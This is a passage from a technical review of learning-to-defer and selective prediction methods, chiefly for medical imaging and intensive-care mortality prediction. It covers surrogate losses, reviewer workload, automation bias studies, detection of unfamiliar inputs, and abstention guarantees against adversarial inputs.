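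Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that detects melanoma but is unreliable on melanomas without pigment. A rule based on the model's uncertainty would send those patients to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognizing such melanomas, the model should make the prediction even when it is uncertain. Real decision data were hard to get, so they tested their method with simulated decision-makers, including a biased one and one who was inconsistent on some groups. Deferral improved the accuracy or fairness of the whole system even with these two.

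Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, gave the problem a form that works for any number of classes. Let d(x) be 1 if the system defers input x and 0 if it predicts. Training should minimize the average of

(1 − d(x)) × model's loss + d(x) × (reviewer's loss + k).

With 0–1 loss and no review cost, the best rule is to defer whenever the reviewer's chance of being right is at least the probability of the most likely class.

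Developers can't easily minimize this objective directly because it counts errors. A tiny change to a network's weights usually changes no decision, so the count stays the same and provides no direction for adjusting them. Developers instead minimize a surrogate loss, a smooth function whose minimum should lead to the same decisions.

Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate treats deferral as an extra class. The network gives a share to each diagnosis and a share to "defer", and the shares add up to 1. For each training case, the loss is

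−ln(share of the true class) − ln(share of "defer"), with the second term included only if the reviewer was right.

Let A be the reviewer's chance of being right on a given input. In the average loss, the logarithm of each class's share is weighted by that class's true probability, and the logarithm of the share for "defer" is weighted by A. The weights add up to 1 + A, so the average loss is lowest when each share equals its weight divided by 1 + A. Here are the best shares for a patient with a 35% risk of death.

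| Option | Weight | Share if the reviewer is right 85% of the time | Share if the reviewer is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict survival | 0.65 | 0.351 | 0.406 |
| Predict death | 0.35 | 0.189 | 0.219 |
| Defer | A | 0.459 | 0.375 |

The system takes the option with the largest share, so it defers to the first reviewer but not to the second. This version ignores the cost of review and would defer even to a reviewer who is right 66% of the time. A more general version of the surrogate accounts for a fee by weighting each option by the difference between its cost and that of the most expensive option.

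### What consistency guarantees

Mozannar and Sontag prove that their surrogate loss is consistent, which means that minimizing it over all possible functions gives the best deferral rule. The proof doesn't show how close a particular network will get to that rule when trained on a limited number of cases, or that the rule will still suit a reviewer whose habits change.

Comparing separately trained estimates of r(x) and e(x) is also consistent, but it can do much worse when the model is too simple to fit every patient. Mozannar and Sontag illustrate this with two groups of cases that one straight line can't classify. In a simpler example, a model must use one blood-pressure rule for everyone. The 60 patients in group A die if their pressure is low and survive if it is high, and the reverse is true for the 40 patients in group B. The reviewer is always right about group A and wrong about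 30% of group B.

Trained alone, the model learns the rule for the larger group, A, and is wrong about all of group B. The hospital then defers group B to the reviewer, who makes 12 errors. With joint training, the model learns the rule for group B and defers group A to the reviewer, and neither makes an error. If each error adds 10 to the loss and each review adds 0.5, the total is 140 with separate training and 30 with joint training.

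Joint training makes the model depend on the reviewer. If this reviewer leaves and nobody takes over, the jointly trained model is wrong about all 60 patients in group A. Madras and colleagues suggest preventing the deferral decision from influencing how the predictor learns, so that the model can still predict well by itself.

*Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2024) studies guarantees for the limited families of models that developers use in practice. One guarantee is that if some system in the family has zero loss, minimizing the surrogate within the family finds such a system. Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate lacks this guarantee. Mao and colleagues construct surrogates that have it and are also consistent in the original sense.

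The zero-loss condition is very hard for a hospital to meet, because the model or the reviewer must be right on every case and the system must always choose the right one. If each review adds to the loss, a system that ever defers can't reach zero loss, so the guarantee applies only when a model in the family is perfect by itself. Mao and colleagues also prove bounds that relate the remaining error in the surrogate to that in the deferral loss, without requiring a perfect system.

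Adding an uncertainty score to learning to defer can reduce the number of deferrals. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2022) tested this on chest X-rays with fluid around the lung. Adding the uncertainty score cut deferrals from 69% of patients to 36%. The F1 score, which combines the share of true cases found with the share of positive diagnoses that are correct, was 0.96 both with and without it.

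### Several experts

When several reviewers are available, the system chooses the one with the lowest expected loss, including fees. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick, 2023) extends Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate loss by giving each expert a separate "defer" option, and proves that the resulting loss is consistent.

The extended surrogate can give impossible estimates of an expert's accuracy. It implies that an expert's chance of being right is that expert's share divided by one minus the sum of all the experts' shares. If a network gives two experts shares of 0.3 and 0.4, the second expert's implied chance is 0.4/0.3, or 133%. An error in one expert's share also distorts the estimates for the others. These errors matter if the hospital has to weigh a specialist's accuracy against a higher fee.

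Verma and colleagues propose an alternative that estimates each expert's accuracy with a separate yes-or-no prediction. These estimates always lie between 0 and 1 and don't affect each other, but the researchers found trade-offs between the two methods in practice.

Standard training methods need every expert's decision on every training case, which can be expensive. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that requests fewer decisions. For each case, it picks one expert at random and may then request that expert's decision. A request is more likely if the deferral rules still under consideration differ strongly in how they treat that expert. The algorithm corrects for this selection by giving more weight to decisions it was less likely to request, so a decision that had a one-in-five chance of being requested counts five times.

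On data sets with two classes and two experts, the algorithm needed roughly 35–40% of the usual number of expert decisions and reached about the same accuracy. With more classes and more experts, it needed less than 30%. Much of the reduction comes from asking at most one expert per case, which halves the number of decisions with two experts and cuts it by 96% with 26. The experts were simulated, and each was always right about one class and guessed at random on the rest. Human expertise rarely divides this neatly. The reduction applies only to decisions used in training, so it doesn't limit how many cases the finished system sends to reviewers.

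### Limited reviewer time

If reviewers can't take every case that meets the deferral rule, the hospital should rank cases by the expected saving, r(x) − e(x) − k, and defer those with the largest saving first until reviewers run out of time or the saving reaches zero. Suppose there are 40 cases of each of these kinds per day.

| Kind of case | Model's error rate | Reviewer's error rate | Saving per review |
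|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 42% | −0.2 |
| 2 | 35% | 15% | 1.5 |
| 3 | 20% | 2% | 1.3 |

With time for 40 reviews, the hospital saves 60 by deferring the second kind. If it defers the most uncertain predictions instead, it defers the first kind and loses 8. With time for 80 reviews, it saves 112 if it ranks predictions by saving and 52 if it ranks them by uncertainty. The hospital can also use the ranking by saving to value extra staff time, since a 41st review would save another 1.3.

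A threshold that sends reviewers a number of cases they can handle on average can still overload them on some days. If cases arrive independently and an average of 40 per day need review, a team that can review 40 per day gets more than that on about 46% of days. The extra cases have to wait, or reviewers hurry and their error rate rises.

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) directly limited the deferral rate. Their system checks wildlife photographs for animals and defers when the model's score lies between two thresholds. They chose the thresholds that gave the highest accuracy within a set deferral rate. At a rate of 1%, people would review about 1,000 of 109,000 images a month, which would take at most three hours. The paper compares this with 302 hours without the system, but that figure assumes ten seconds for every image. If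 easy images took one second, which the paper allows for, checking everything would take about 33 hours.

### Reporting normal chest X-rays

Reviewer shortages are a major reason for interest in deferral in medical imaging. One proposal is for AI to report the chest X-rays that it confidently finds normal and leave the rest to radiologists. *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload* (Schalekamp, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) estimated the effect using 1,670 old X-rays from two Dutch hospitals, so the results did not affect any patient's care. The researchers ran a commercial system on the X-rays and compared its output with the judgement of three chest radiologists, who found 479 of them normal.

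| Threshold | Films excluded | Share of normal films excluded | Reduction in films to report | Clinically relevant findings missed | Urgent findings missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 314 | 53% | 15.1% | 11 | 4 |
| Manufacturer's default | 753 | 92% | 36.2% | 81 | 28 |

The system missed no critical findings, such as a collapsed lung, at either threshold. The conservative threshold excluded 314 films, and 1.3% of them had an urgent finding. The default threshold excluded another 439, and 5.5% of those had an urgent finding, about four times the rate in the first group.

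The sample is small for such rare errors. With four misses in 314 films, the binomial method gives an upper limit of 2.9% at 95% confidence. Even this limit is a little optimistic, because the researchers set the conservative threshold on the same films.

The misses also differed in importance. One was a mass near the root of the lung that a CT scan confirmed, and another was a nodule that earlier scans had shown to be stable. Radiologists miss findings too, and Schalekamp and colleagues cite a Danish study in which radiologists' original reports caught 93.5% of critical abnormalities. Applying the deferral rule requires both error rates on the same films. The researchers also warn that the time saved is probably below 15%, because radiologists read normal films quickly.

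*Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 11 studies of such systems and concludes that the technology is ready for clinical use. That conclusion seems too strong, because only two of the studies were prospective and only one, which Vasilev also led, was a large study in live use.

The review also mislabels two figures. It reports that the systems sorted a weighted average of 42.3% of films without a radiologist, but this is the plain mean over 12 data sets. Weighting by the number of films gives about 77%, mostly because of three very large studies. The review also lists 53% as the share of films sorted in the Dutch study, but that is the share among normal films only. The share among all the analysed films was 18.8%.

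In the live study, the system sorted 54.8% of 575,549 films as normal and missed 290 abnormal ones, or about 9 in every 10,000 films it sorted as normal. The study also lists no false alarms among about 260,000 flagged films. If that is right, 45% of people in a preventive programme had an abnormal X-ray, although the review gives a usual range of 1% to 20%. Perhaps the researchers counted every flagged film as abnormal. The low miss rate is encouraging, but it depends on how thoroughly someone checked the films sorted as normal.

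A hospital also can't assume that the error rate among films sorted as normal elsewhere will apply to its own patients. By the review's figures, a system at visa-screening centres in the United Arab Emirates detected 96.2% of abnormal films, and one at a Singapore hospital detected 97.6%. But 0.08% of the films sorted as normal at the visa centres were abnormal, compared with 5.0% at the hospital. The hospital's rate was higher because 61% of its patients' films were abnormal, compared with 1.5% of the visa applicants' films.

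In the United Kingdom, the law doesn't yet allow AI to report X-rays on its own, because a human operator must sign each report. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, propose a way to change this, and point to an estimated 330,000 X-rays that have waited more than 30 days for a report. Clinicians could still ask a radiologist to look at an X-ray, which would help when the clinician knows something the image doesn't show. For example, a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even after a normal X-ray.

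Nash and colleagues also suggest that radiologists report a random sample of the films that AI has classified as normal. Without such audits, a hospital would learn of most misses only when patients came back ill. But audits for rare errors take a lot of work. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most one in 1,000, radiologists would have to check about 3,000 films without finding a miss.

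Removing normal films could also affect the radiologists who review the rest. They would see a higher share of difficult cases, which may tire them, and they might lose their sense of what a normal film looks like. Their error rate on deferred films could then be higher than in past records.

### Referring uncertain mammograms

In breast screening, the system can also flag possible cancers when it is confident. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues simulated this with records from the German screening programme in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (2022). The system marks a mammogram as normal if its score is below one threshold and warns of possible cancer if the score is above a second, higher threshold. A radiologist decides the cases in between. The table shows results for 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations from two screening sites that supplied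 no training data.

| Who decides | Cancers detected | Normal examinations correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| AI on every case | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| AI if confident, otherwise a radiologist | 89.8% | 94.3% |

The AI did worse than the radiologists overall, but the two combined did better than either alone because the AI was more accurate than the radiologists on the cases where it was confident. The deferral rule depends on this case-by-case comparison. The system correctly marked 63.0% of examinations as normal, so they would no longer need a radiologist's decision.

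The hospital can choose thresholds to favour detection, fewer false alarms or a lower workload. One pair of thresholds raised detection to 93.3%, but the share of normal examinations correctly identified fell to 91.0%, and only 44.5% of examinations were marked as normal. With another pair, 73.8% were marked as normal and there were fewer false alarms, with no significant change in detection.

These results are all simulated. Leibig and colleagues combined the AI's confident calls with decisions radiologists had made years earlier without AI, and assumed radiologists would accept every confident call, even the wrong ones. In practice, the system would offer a prefilled normal report or a warning, and the radiologist would make the final decision. The data include only cancers that screening had found, so the percentages don't count cancers that both of the programme's readers missed. Vara,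 a company that develops such systems, funded the study and employed several of the researchers. Radiologists' actual responses can be measured only in live screening, which is the setting of *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*.

The comparison can also depend on how the reviewers' error rate was measured. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, describes a review of 16 studies. In tests where radiologists read a selected set of mammograms, AI distinguished cancers from normal images better than they did, with an AUROC of 0.87 against 0.81. AI did about as well as radiologists when compared with their past decisions in ordinary screening. A hospital that estimates e(x) from a test on selected mammograms may therefore underrate its own staff and defer too little.

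### Referring uncertain liver scans

Some systems learn when to defer without retraining the diagnostic model. CoDoC, developed by researchers at Google, uses past cases to learn at which confidence scores clinicians do better than the model. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar idea for grading liver scarring on CT scans. A decision model uses the diagnostic model's confidence to estimate how much better a radiologist's reading would be, and defers unless the estimate is negative.

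This study was also retrospective. The last three columns of the table give an accuracy score for ordered grades, which is 1 for a perfect ranking.

| Patients | Deferred | Deferrals where the radiologist's reading helped | Model alone | Radiologists alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 192 from the original hospital | 36 | 23 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| 99 from a second hospital | 26 | 19 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
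| 50 from a third hospital | 4 | 3 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

The gains in accuracy are small. At the second hospital, the combined system only matched the radiologists. The stronger result is that radiologists had to read only 8% to 26% of the scans to reach about the same accuracy. About a third of the deferrals brought no improvement.

### Telling reviewers that the model deferred

The retrospective simulations use decisions that doctors made without AI. Their estimates hold only if a reviewer decides the same way after learning that a model has withheld its prediction. Two experiments tested this assumption, with different results.

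Bondi and colleagues asked 198 people recruited online to look for animals in 80 photographs. A model had deferred on all 80, but the participants didn't know that. Some photographs came with a message that the model had deferred, some with the model's prediction, some with both and some with neither. Participants were right 61.9% of the time when they saw only the deferral message and 58.4% when they saw no message. The researchers suggest that people concentrated harder once they knew an image was difficult.

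Showing the prediction made people less accurate overall. Compared with no message, showing the prediction alone raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points on photographs the model had classified correctly, but lowered it by 8.7 points on those it had classified wrongly. People were also more likely to follow the model when they were unsure. If a system defers because its prediction is doubtful, hiding that prediction seems sensible.

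The experiment also shows that people can struggle with the same images as the model, which limits the benefit of deferral. Without seeing the model's prediction, participants correctly classified 66.3% of the photographs that the model had got right, but only 50.5% of those it had got wrong. The researchers had chosen equal numbers of each. Among all the images that the system deferred, the model was right 57.7% of the time. Reweighting the participants' results to match that proportion gives them an accuracy of about 60%, hardly better than the model's. The project's regular volunteers may do better than these participants, who were recruited online.

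*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) studied 259 clinicians who treat patients with acute respiratory failure. The patients could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of these, and each condition has its own standard treatment. Every clinician first judged three written cases without AI. In six more cases, one randomly chosen group saw all of the AI model's predictions, while the other saw its predictions for some diagnoses and a message that it had deferred on the rest.

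The table covers the diagnoses that the model predicted incorrectly, plus a few correct predictions that the researchers withheld to imitate an imperfect system.

| What clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The model's prediction | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A message that the model deferred | 55% | 42% | 41% |

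Hiding the wrong predictions brought unneeded treatments back to their usual level. But clinicians still missed 42% of needed treatments, compared with 31% without AI, a statistically significant increase. Overall accuracy fell from 62% to 55%, which was not statistically significant. Clinicians may have read the message as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though everyone in this group had to confirm beforehand that it didn't mean that. They may also have focused on the diagnoses for which the model showed a prediction. In respiratory failure, a missed treatment may do more harm than an unneeded one, so the loss can be higher even when overall accuracy is similar.

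The researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, so the study doesn't measure how a working deferral system would perform. Only about 11% of the withheld predictions were correct, whereas a real system would show some wrong predictions and withhold many more correct ones. The cases without AI always came first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the comparison. The researchers also found a fault in the survey's selection procedure after collecting the data.

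The two experiments differ in ways that could explain the opposite results. In the wildlife task, each image needed one answer, and the message was about that answer. The clinicians had several diagnoses to consider and saw the model's predictions for only some of them. A hospital therefore has to measure e(x) with its own reviewers, using the screen and message they will see in practice.

In the example of 100 hard cases, even a modest rise in the better reviewer's error rate, from 15% to 22% once the deferral message appears, would reduce the saving from 150 to 80. Experience with AI may reduce the effect. Among clinicians who had used AI tools before, the rate of missed treatments was only 2 percentage points higher than without AI, compared with 13 points among the others. Jabbour and colleagues didn't test this difference for significance, and the experienced group was also older and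 included more physicians, so the cause could be something other than familiarity with AI.

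## Confident errors on unfamiliar inputs, and guarantees that survive them

A hospital can defer a case only if something marks it as doubtful. A model can be confident and wrong about patients unlike any in its training data, and a threshold on its uncertainty score won't send those patients to a doctor. An error limit certified from a calibration sample doesn't cover them either, because it holds only if future cases come from the same population. Some guarantees still hold when the population changes, but each relies on other assumptions. Most limit the number of errors over many cases, so a single prediction can still have a large loss.

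### Intensive-care patients missing from the training data

In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà tested whether uncertainty scores can pick out unfamiliar patients. They trained models to predict death in hospital using data from the first 48 hours of intensive care. The data came from 21,139 stays in MIMIC-III and 38,072 in eICU, which covers many US hospitals. Each model used 588 features summarizing 14 measurements, such as heart rate and blood pH.

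The classifiers included logistic regression, single networks, dropout, three kinds of ensemble and a Bayesian network. The uncertainty scores were the top probability, entropy, the standard deviation among predictions and mutual information. The researchers also tried two simple models that don't use the outcome and measure how unusual a patient's features are. One was an autoencoder, a network trained to compress an input and then reconstruct it. The other was probabilistic principal component analysis, which estimates how probable the features are.

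For each test, the researchers left one group of patients, defined by age, ethnicity, sex, type of admission or diagnosis, out of training. They then measured how well each score separated that group from familiar patients. For nearly all groups, detection was close to chance. Newborns were the exception, as in the earlier experiment by Ruhe and colleagues. They also differed most from the other patients, with significant differences in 70% of features. But elective admissions differed in 64%, and the classifiers did especially badly at detecting them.

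The table shows how well the models predicted death in three of the groups from MIMIC-III. It leaves out the Bayesian network.

| Group left out of training | Detected as unfamiliar? | AUROC for predicting death |
|---|---|---|
| None (familiar patients) | | 0.84–0.85 |
| Newborns | Yes | 0.34–0.47 |
| Emergency and urgent admissions | Barely | 0.71–0.74 |
| Elective admissions | No | 0.86–0.88 |

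Emergency admissions are the dangerous case, because the predictions got much worse and the scores gave almost no warning. Some of the decline may come from a lack of training data, since these patients made up 87% of the stays and the models were trained only on the rest. The models did slightly better on elective admissions than on familiar patients, so a perfect detector of unfamiliar patients would have withheld those predictions for no benefit.

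The Bayesian network fitted the data poorly. Its AUROC for predicting death was only 0.63 on familiar patients and 0.43, worse than guessing, on emergency admissions. These tests are therefore weak evidence about Bayesian networks that fit well.

The researchers also imitated corrupted data by picking one feature at random and multiplying it by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 for every test patient. They repeated this for 100 features. A useful uncertainty score should rise as the values become more extreme. For most classifiers, the AUROC for detecting the corrupted patients fell well below 0.5, so the classifiers were more confident about corrupted patients than about real ones. The two models of unusual features, the Bayesian network and the anchored ensemble, whose training keeps its networks different from each other, did better. The researchers think the Bayesian network did well here mostly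 because it was underfitted.

In a third test, they trained models on one database, either MIMIC-III or eICU, and tested them on the other. A plot of the features showed almost no overlap between the two databases, but most classifiers' scores didn't reliably distinguish them. The Bayesian network and the anchored ensemble did comparatively well when trained on MIMIC-III, but not when trained on eICU. The classifiers still predicted death well, with an AUROC of at least 0.84 for all except the Bayesian network.

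### Why confidence levels off far from the data

Ulmer and Cinà later proved a theorem that helps explain the results with corrupted features. It covers networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise.

For any input, some units are on and the rest are off. While that pattern stays the same, the network's raw outputs are a linear function of the input, Vx + a, where V is a table of slopes. A network has a finite number of patterns. The inputs that share a pattern form a convex region, which a straight line can't leave and then re-enter. If one feature keeps increasing, the input moves along a straight line and eventually enters a region it never leaves. From then on, each raw output changes at a constant rate. If the rates differ, the gaps between the outputs grow without limit, and the network gives nearly all the probability to one class.

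Suppose that in this last region the log-odds of death are −2 + 0.3z, where z is a blood test result in standard units. The predicted risk is 15% at z = 1 and 73% at z = 10. At z = 100, which a misplaced decimal point could produce, the predicted risk differs from 100% by less than one in a trillion.

Averaging several networks may not help, because each network has its own last region and its own slopes. If the predicted risk rises with z in all five networks, they all eventually predict death with near certainty. Their spread then falls to zero, and the bound based on spread does not cap the log loss. If the risk rises in three networks and falls in two, the average settles at 60% and the spread at 0.24. Ulmer and Cinà prove that the top probability, variance, entropy and mutual information all converge to fixed values as the feature grows.

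The fixed level can be high. With the three-to-two split, a hospital would rightly withhold the prediction. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that an ensemble will miss unfamiliar inputs, although Ulmer and Cinà conclude that these methods can't detect them reliably. They prove near-certainty only for a single network, and only if the feature has a different slope for each class.

The proof also requires every entry of V to be nonzero in the last region, for every network. This condition fails if a feature stops affecting one of the outputs, for example when the input moves parallel to a boundary between two predicted classes. It failed at about 6% of the plotted points in one of the paper's artificial examples. The feature must also be able to grow without limit, which rules out categorical features such as sex or type of admission. Ulmer and Cinà left open whether the result extends to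 GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU that is common in language models.

A hospital can catch a heart rate of 10,000 with a simple range check. Patients with ordinary values in an unusual combination are harder to catch, and the theorem doesn't apply to them. Many of the emergency admissions were probably such patients.

### How a valid limit fails when the patients change

Suppose a system's threshold lets through predictions for both routine cases and people with a rare infection. The model's error rate is 0.5% on routine cases and 20% on infections. An outbreak then makes the infection ten times as common.

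| | Routine cases | Infections | Error rate on used predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration sample | 98% | 2% | 0.89% |
| During the outbreak | 80% | 20% | 4.4% |

Before the outbreak, the hospital finds nine errors in 1,000 used predictions, so the binomial method gives a limit of about 1.6% with 95% confidence. That limit is valid for the old mix of patients, but during the outbreak the true error rate is nearly three times as high. The model, its uncertainty scores and its accuracy on each kind of patient haven't changed. Collecting more calibration cases from before the outbreak would only bring the limit closer to the old error rate of 0.89%. Conformal risk control fails in the same way, because the new patients aren't exchangeable with the calibration cases.

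A hospital that knows how the mix of inputs has changed can still limit the average loss. If the expected loss on each kind of input stays the same and no kind becomes more than Λ times as common, the average loss can grow by at most a factor of Λ. Here Λ is 10, so the error rate is at most 8.9%.

The hospital can lower this limit by withholding predictions for kinds of patients that have become too common. With Λ = 2, it would use predictions for infected patients in only 4% of cases, twice their old share, and withhold the other 16%. The system would then use a wrong prediction in at most 1.78% of cases, and in 1.2% of cases in this example.

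The hospital must know how common each kind of input was before and is now, which is very hard to estimate with 588 features. If the inputs include the date, every new patient differs from all those in training, and the rule withholds every prediction. The method also fails if a new treatment changes the risk of death for patients with the same features.

### Predicting only where every possible rule agrees

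Suppose a disease is present exactly when a patient's blood lactate is above some unknown cutoff. In the training data, the highest level in a patient without the disease is 2.1, and the lowest in a patient with it is 3.0. Any cutoff between these levels fits the data, so the rules that fit disagree only about patients between 2.1 and 3.0. A system that withholds predictions in this range is right about everyone else, including a patient with a level of 15, far above any in the training data.

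El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) studied the general form of this strategy in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*. The developer chooses a class of rules in advance, keeps those that classify every training case correctly, and uses a prediction only where all the remaining rules agree. If the true rule is in the class, it is never discarded, so every prediction used is correct. An ensemble of five networks lacks this guarantee because it contains only a few of the rules that fit the data.

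The guarantee of zero errors holds for any input, however unfamiliar. El-Yaniv and Wiener also prove that no other strategy with this guarantee can use more predictions. For a class of N rules and m training cases, they show that with probability at least 1 − δ,

coverage ≥ 1 − (N ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/m.

Here are the limits at 95% confidence.

| Rules in the class | Training cases | Lowest possible coverage |
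|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 92.8% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 99.3% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 30.4% |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 93.0% |

This limit on withheld cases applies only to patients from the training population. If a new ward's patients all have lactate levels between 2.1 and 3.0, the system withholds every prediction.

For infinite classes of classifiers, coverage can be zero even in the training population. El-Yaniv and Wiener give an example with two groups of points on facing arcs, which a straight line can separate. Each arc bulges towards the other, so a new point between two training points on the same arc lies slightly beyond the line joining them. Some line that separates all the training data misclassifies the new point, so the system must withhold its prediction, however many training cases it has.

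Coverage is better when the inputs come from a mixture of bell-shaped distributions. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that the strategy for linear classifiers then uses a growing share of its predictions as training data accumulate. But their bound includes a term that grows like (ln m)ᵈ, where m is the number of training cases and d is the number of features. With 37,000 cases and 25 features, (ln m)ᵈ is over 10²⁵, so the bound doesn't guarantee any coverage.

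For linear classifiers, the system can decide whether to withhold a prediction by adding the new patient to the training set with each label in turn, rather than listing all the rules. If a linear rule fits the data both times, the system withholds the prediction.

The most serious weakness is the assumption that labels are noise-free. Two patients with identical records can have different outcomes, so no rule predicts death in intensive care perfectly. Even one wrong label in the training data can eliminate the true rule, and the remaining rules may then all give the same wrong answer.

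Wiener and El-Yaniv (2011), in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, dropped the assumption that a perfect rule exists. Under a condition on the losses, their strategy can match the best rule in the class whenever it makes a prediction, and it withholds fewer predictions as the training sample grows. But the best rule can itself be wrong, so the guarantee no longer rules out errors. Following the strategy exactly also requires finding the rule with the fewest training errors, which can take too much computation, so they used an approximation.

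### Withholding after seeing the new cases

The disagreement strategy withholds so much because it must avoid even a single error. A hospital that accepts a few errors can withhold less, but a single mistake can be repeated many times. Suppose a spammer finds one image that a filter misclassifies and sends a thousand copies. Any system that decides what to withhold before seeing the new images will make a thousand errors unless it withholds its prediction for that image.

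Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, present Rejectron, an algorithm that looks at a batch of new, unlabelled cases before classifying them. An adversary may choose these cases knowing exactly how the classifier works, but the true labelling rule must belong to a known class and stay the same.

1. Train a classifier on the labelled cases.
2. Search the class for a second classifier that agrees with the first on every training case but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the new cases, counting only those not yet withheld.
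3. Withhold every input on which the two disagree, and repeat step 2.
4. Stop when no such second classifier exists.

The true rule agrees with the first classifier on every training case. If the classifier's errors on the new cases the algorithm doesn't withhold made up more than a fraction ε of the batch, the true rule would qualify in step 2 and the algorithm wouldn't have stopped. Those errors therefore make up at most a fraction ε of the batch. The algorithm never withholds a training case, so it should rarely withhold new cases from the same population.

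The size of ε depends on the VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that the rules in a class can label in every possible combination. For linear classifiers with 25 features it is 26. With n training cases, n new cases and VC dimension d, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of errors in the batch and the share of ordinary patients withheld are both at most

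√(2d log₂(2n)/n) + log₂(1/δ)/n.

With 25 features and 95% confidence, this limit is 15% for 37,000 cases of each type and 3.3% for a million of each. They also prove that in some problems any method must have combined errors and false withholding of order √(d/n), so a better algorithm couldn't make the guarantee much stronger in general.

As with conformal risk control, the limit on errors is a share of all cases, including withheld ones, so the error rate among used predictions can be much higher. The system also has no fixed limit on how many unfamiliar cases it withholds. If an adversary has replaced 40% of an ordinary batch, the system may withhold all the replacements and a few ordinary cases.

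Noise makes the guarantee much weaker. If the best rule in the class has an error rate of η on both the old and new cases, no method can guarantee combined rates of error and false withholding below the order of √η, which is 10% when η is 1%.

Goldwasser and colleagues tried a related algorithm on handwriting. The training set contained only lower-case letters, and the test set added either capitals or many copies of letters that the classifier got wrong. The algorithm withheld predictions mostly for these added letters and was highly accurate on the rest. The researchers warn against using the method to compensate for unrepresentative training data. If a face classifier has seen few dark-skinned people, withholding its predictions for them also burdens them, and collecting better data is preferable.

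### When an adversary inserts inputs into a sequence

Many systems must decide on each input as it arrives, without waiting for a batch. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) introduced a model of this setting. Ordinary inputs come from one fixed distribution, but an adversary can insert any number of others. Each true label follows a fixed rule from a known class, and the system normally learns the label after each decision. Mistakes count against the system on every input, but withheld predictions count only on ordinary ones.

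El-Yaniv and Wiener's strategy also makes no mistakes here. How much it withholds depends on the star number of the class. This is the size of the largest set of inputs where, starting from the labels given by one rule in the class, changing any single label produces the labels of another rule in the class. For T inputs and star number s, the best possible system with zero errors withholds at most about s ln T ordinary cases. The star number is 2 for a simple cutoff but infinite for linear classifiers with two or more features. If it is infinite, the share of ordinary cases withheld may never approach zero.

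Allowing some mistakes removes this obstacle for every class with a finite VC dimension. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, first treat the case where the system knows the distribution of ordinary inputs. Their algorithm keeps track of all the rules that fit the labels so far and uses a single number, the potential, to measure how much uncertainty remains among them. The potential is

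the sum over k from 0 to d of βᵏ × (chance that the remaining rules can label k random ordinary inputs in every possible way).

For each new input, the algorithm calculates what the potential would become under each of the two possible labels. If both values are still large, it withholds its prediction. Otherwise it predicts the label with the larger potential, so a mistake leaves only the rules with the smaller one. Each mistake cuts the potential to at most three-quarters of its previous value. The potential starts at no more than (1 + β)ᵈ and never falls below 1, so

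number of mistakes ≤ d ln(1 + β)/ln(4/3).

On average, the system withholds at most 2T/β ordinary cases. With d = 26, T = 10,000 and β = T, it withholds at most two ordinary cases on average and makes at most 832 mistakes. A higher β means more mistakes and less withholding.

A hospital rarely knows the distribution of its ordinary patients. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, gave the first guarantee that doesn't need this knowledge and covers every class with a finite VC dimension. It holds only if the adversary fixes its inserted inputs in advance. Blanchard and colleagues then improved the guarantee and proved that their trade-off can't be improved by more than a constant factor. The table leaves out constants and, in the third row, powers of ln T.

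| Ordinary distribution | Result | Mistakes | Ordinary cases withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* | d² ln T | d |
| Known | Blanchard and colleagues | d ln T | At most 2 |
| Unknown | Yu and Blanchard | T^(3/4) | d²T^(3/4) |
| Unknown | Blanchard and colleagues | √(dT) | √(dT) |

For a million inputs, T^(3/4) is about 32,000 and √T is 1,000. Some mistakes or unnecessary abstentions are unavoidable when the distribution is unknown. Even for a class with VC dimension 1, Yu and Blanchard prove that an adversary can force every system either to make at least 31 mistakes on average or to withhold predictions on at least 500 ordinary cases.

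An adversary that reacts to the system's decisions is harder to handle. Blanchard and colleagues give a guarantee for linear classifiers against such an adversary, but it includes the fifth power of the number of features, which is almost 10 million for 25 features.

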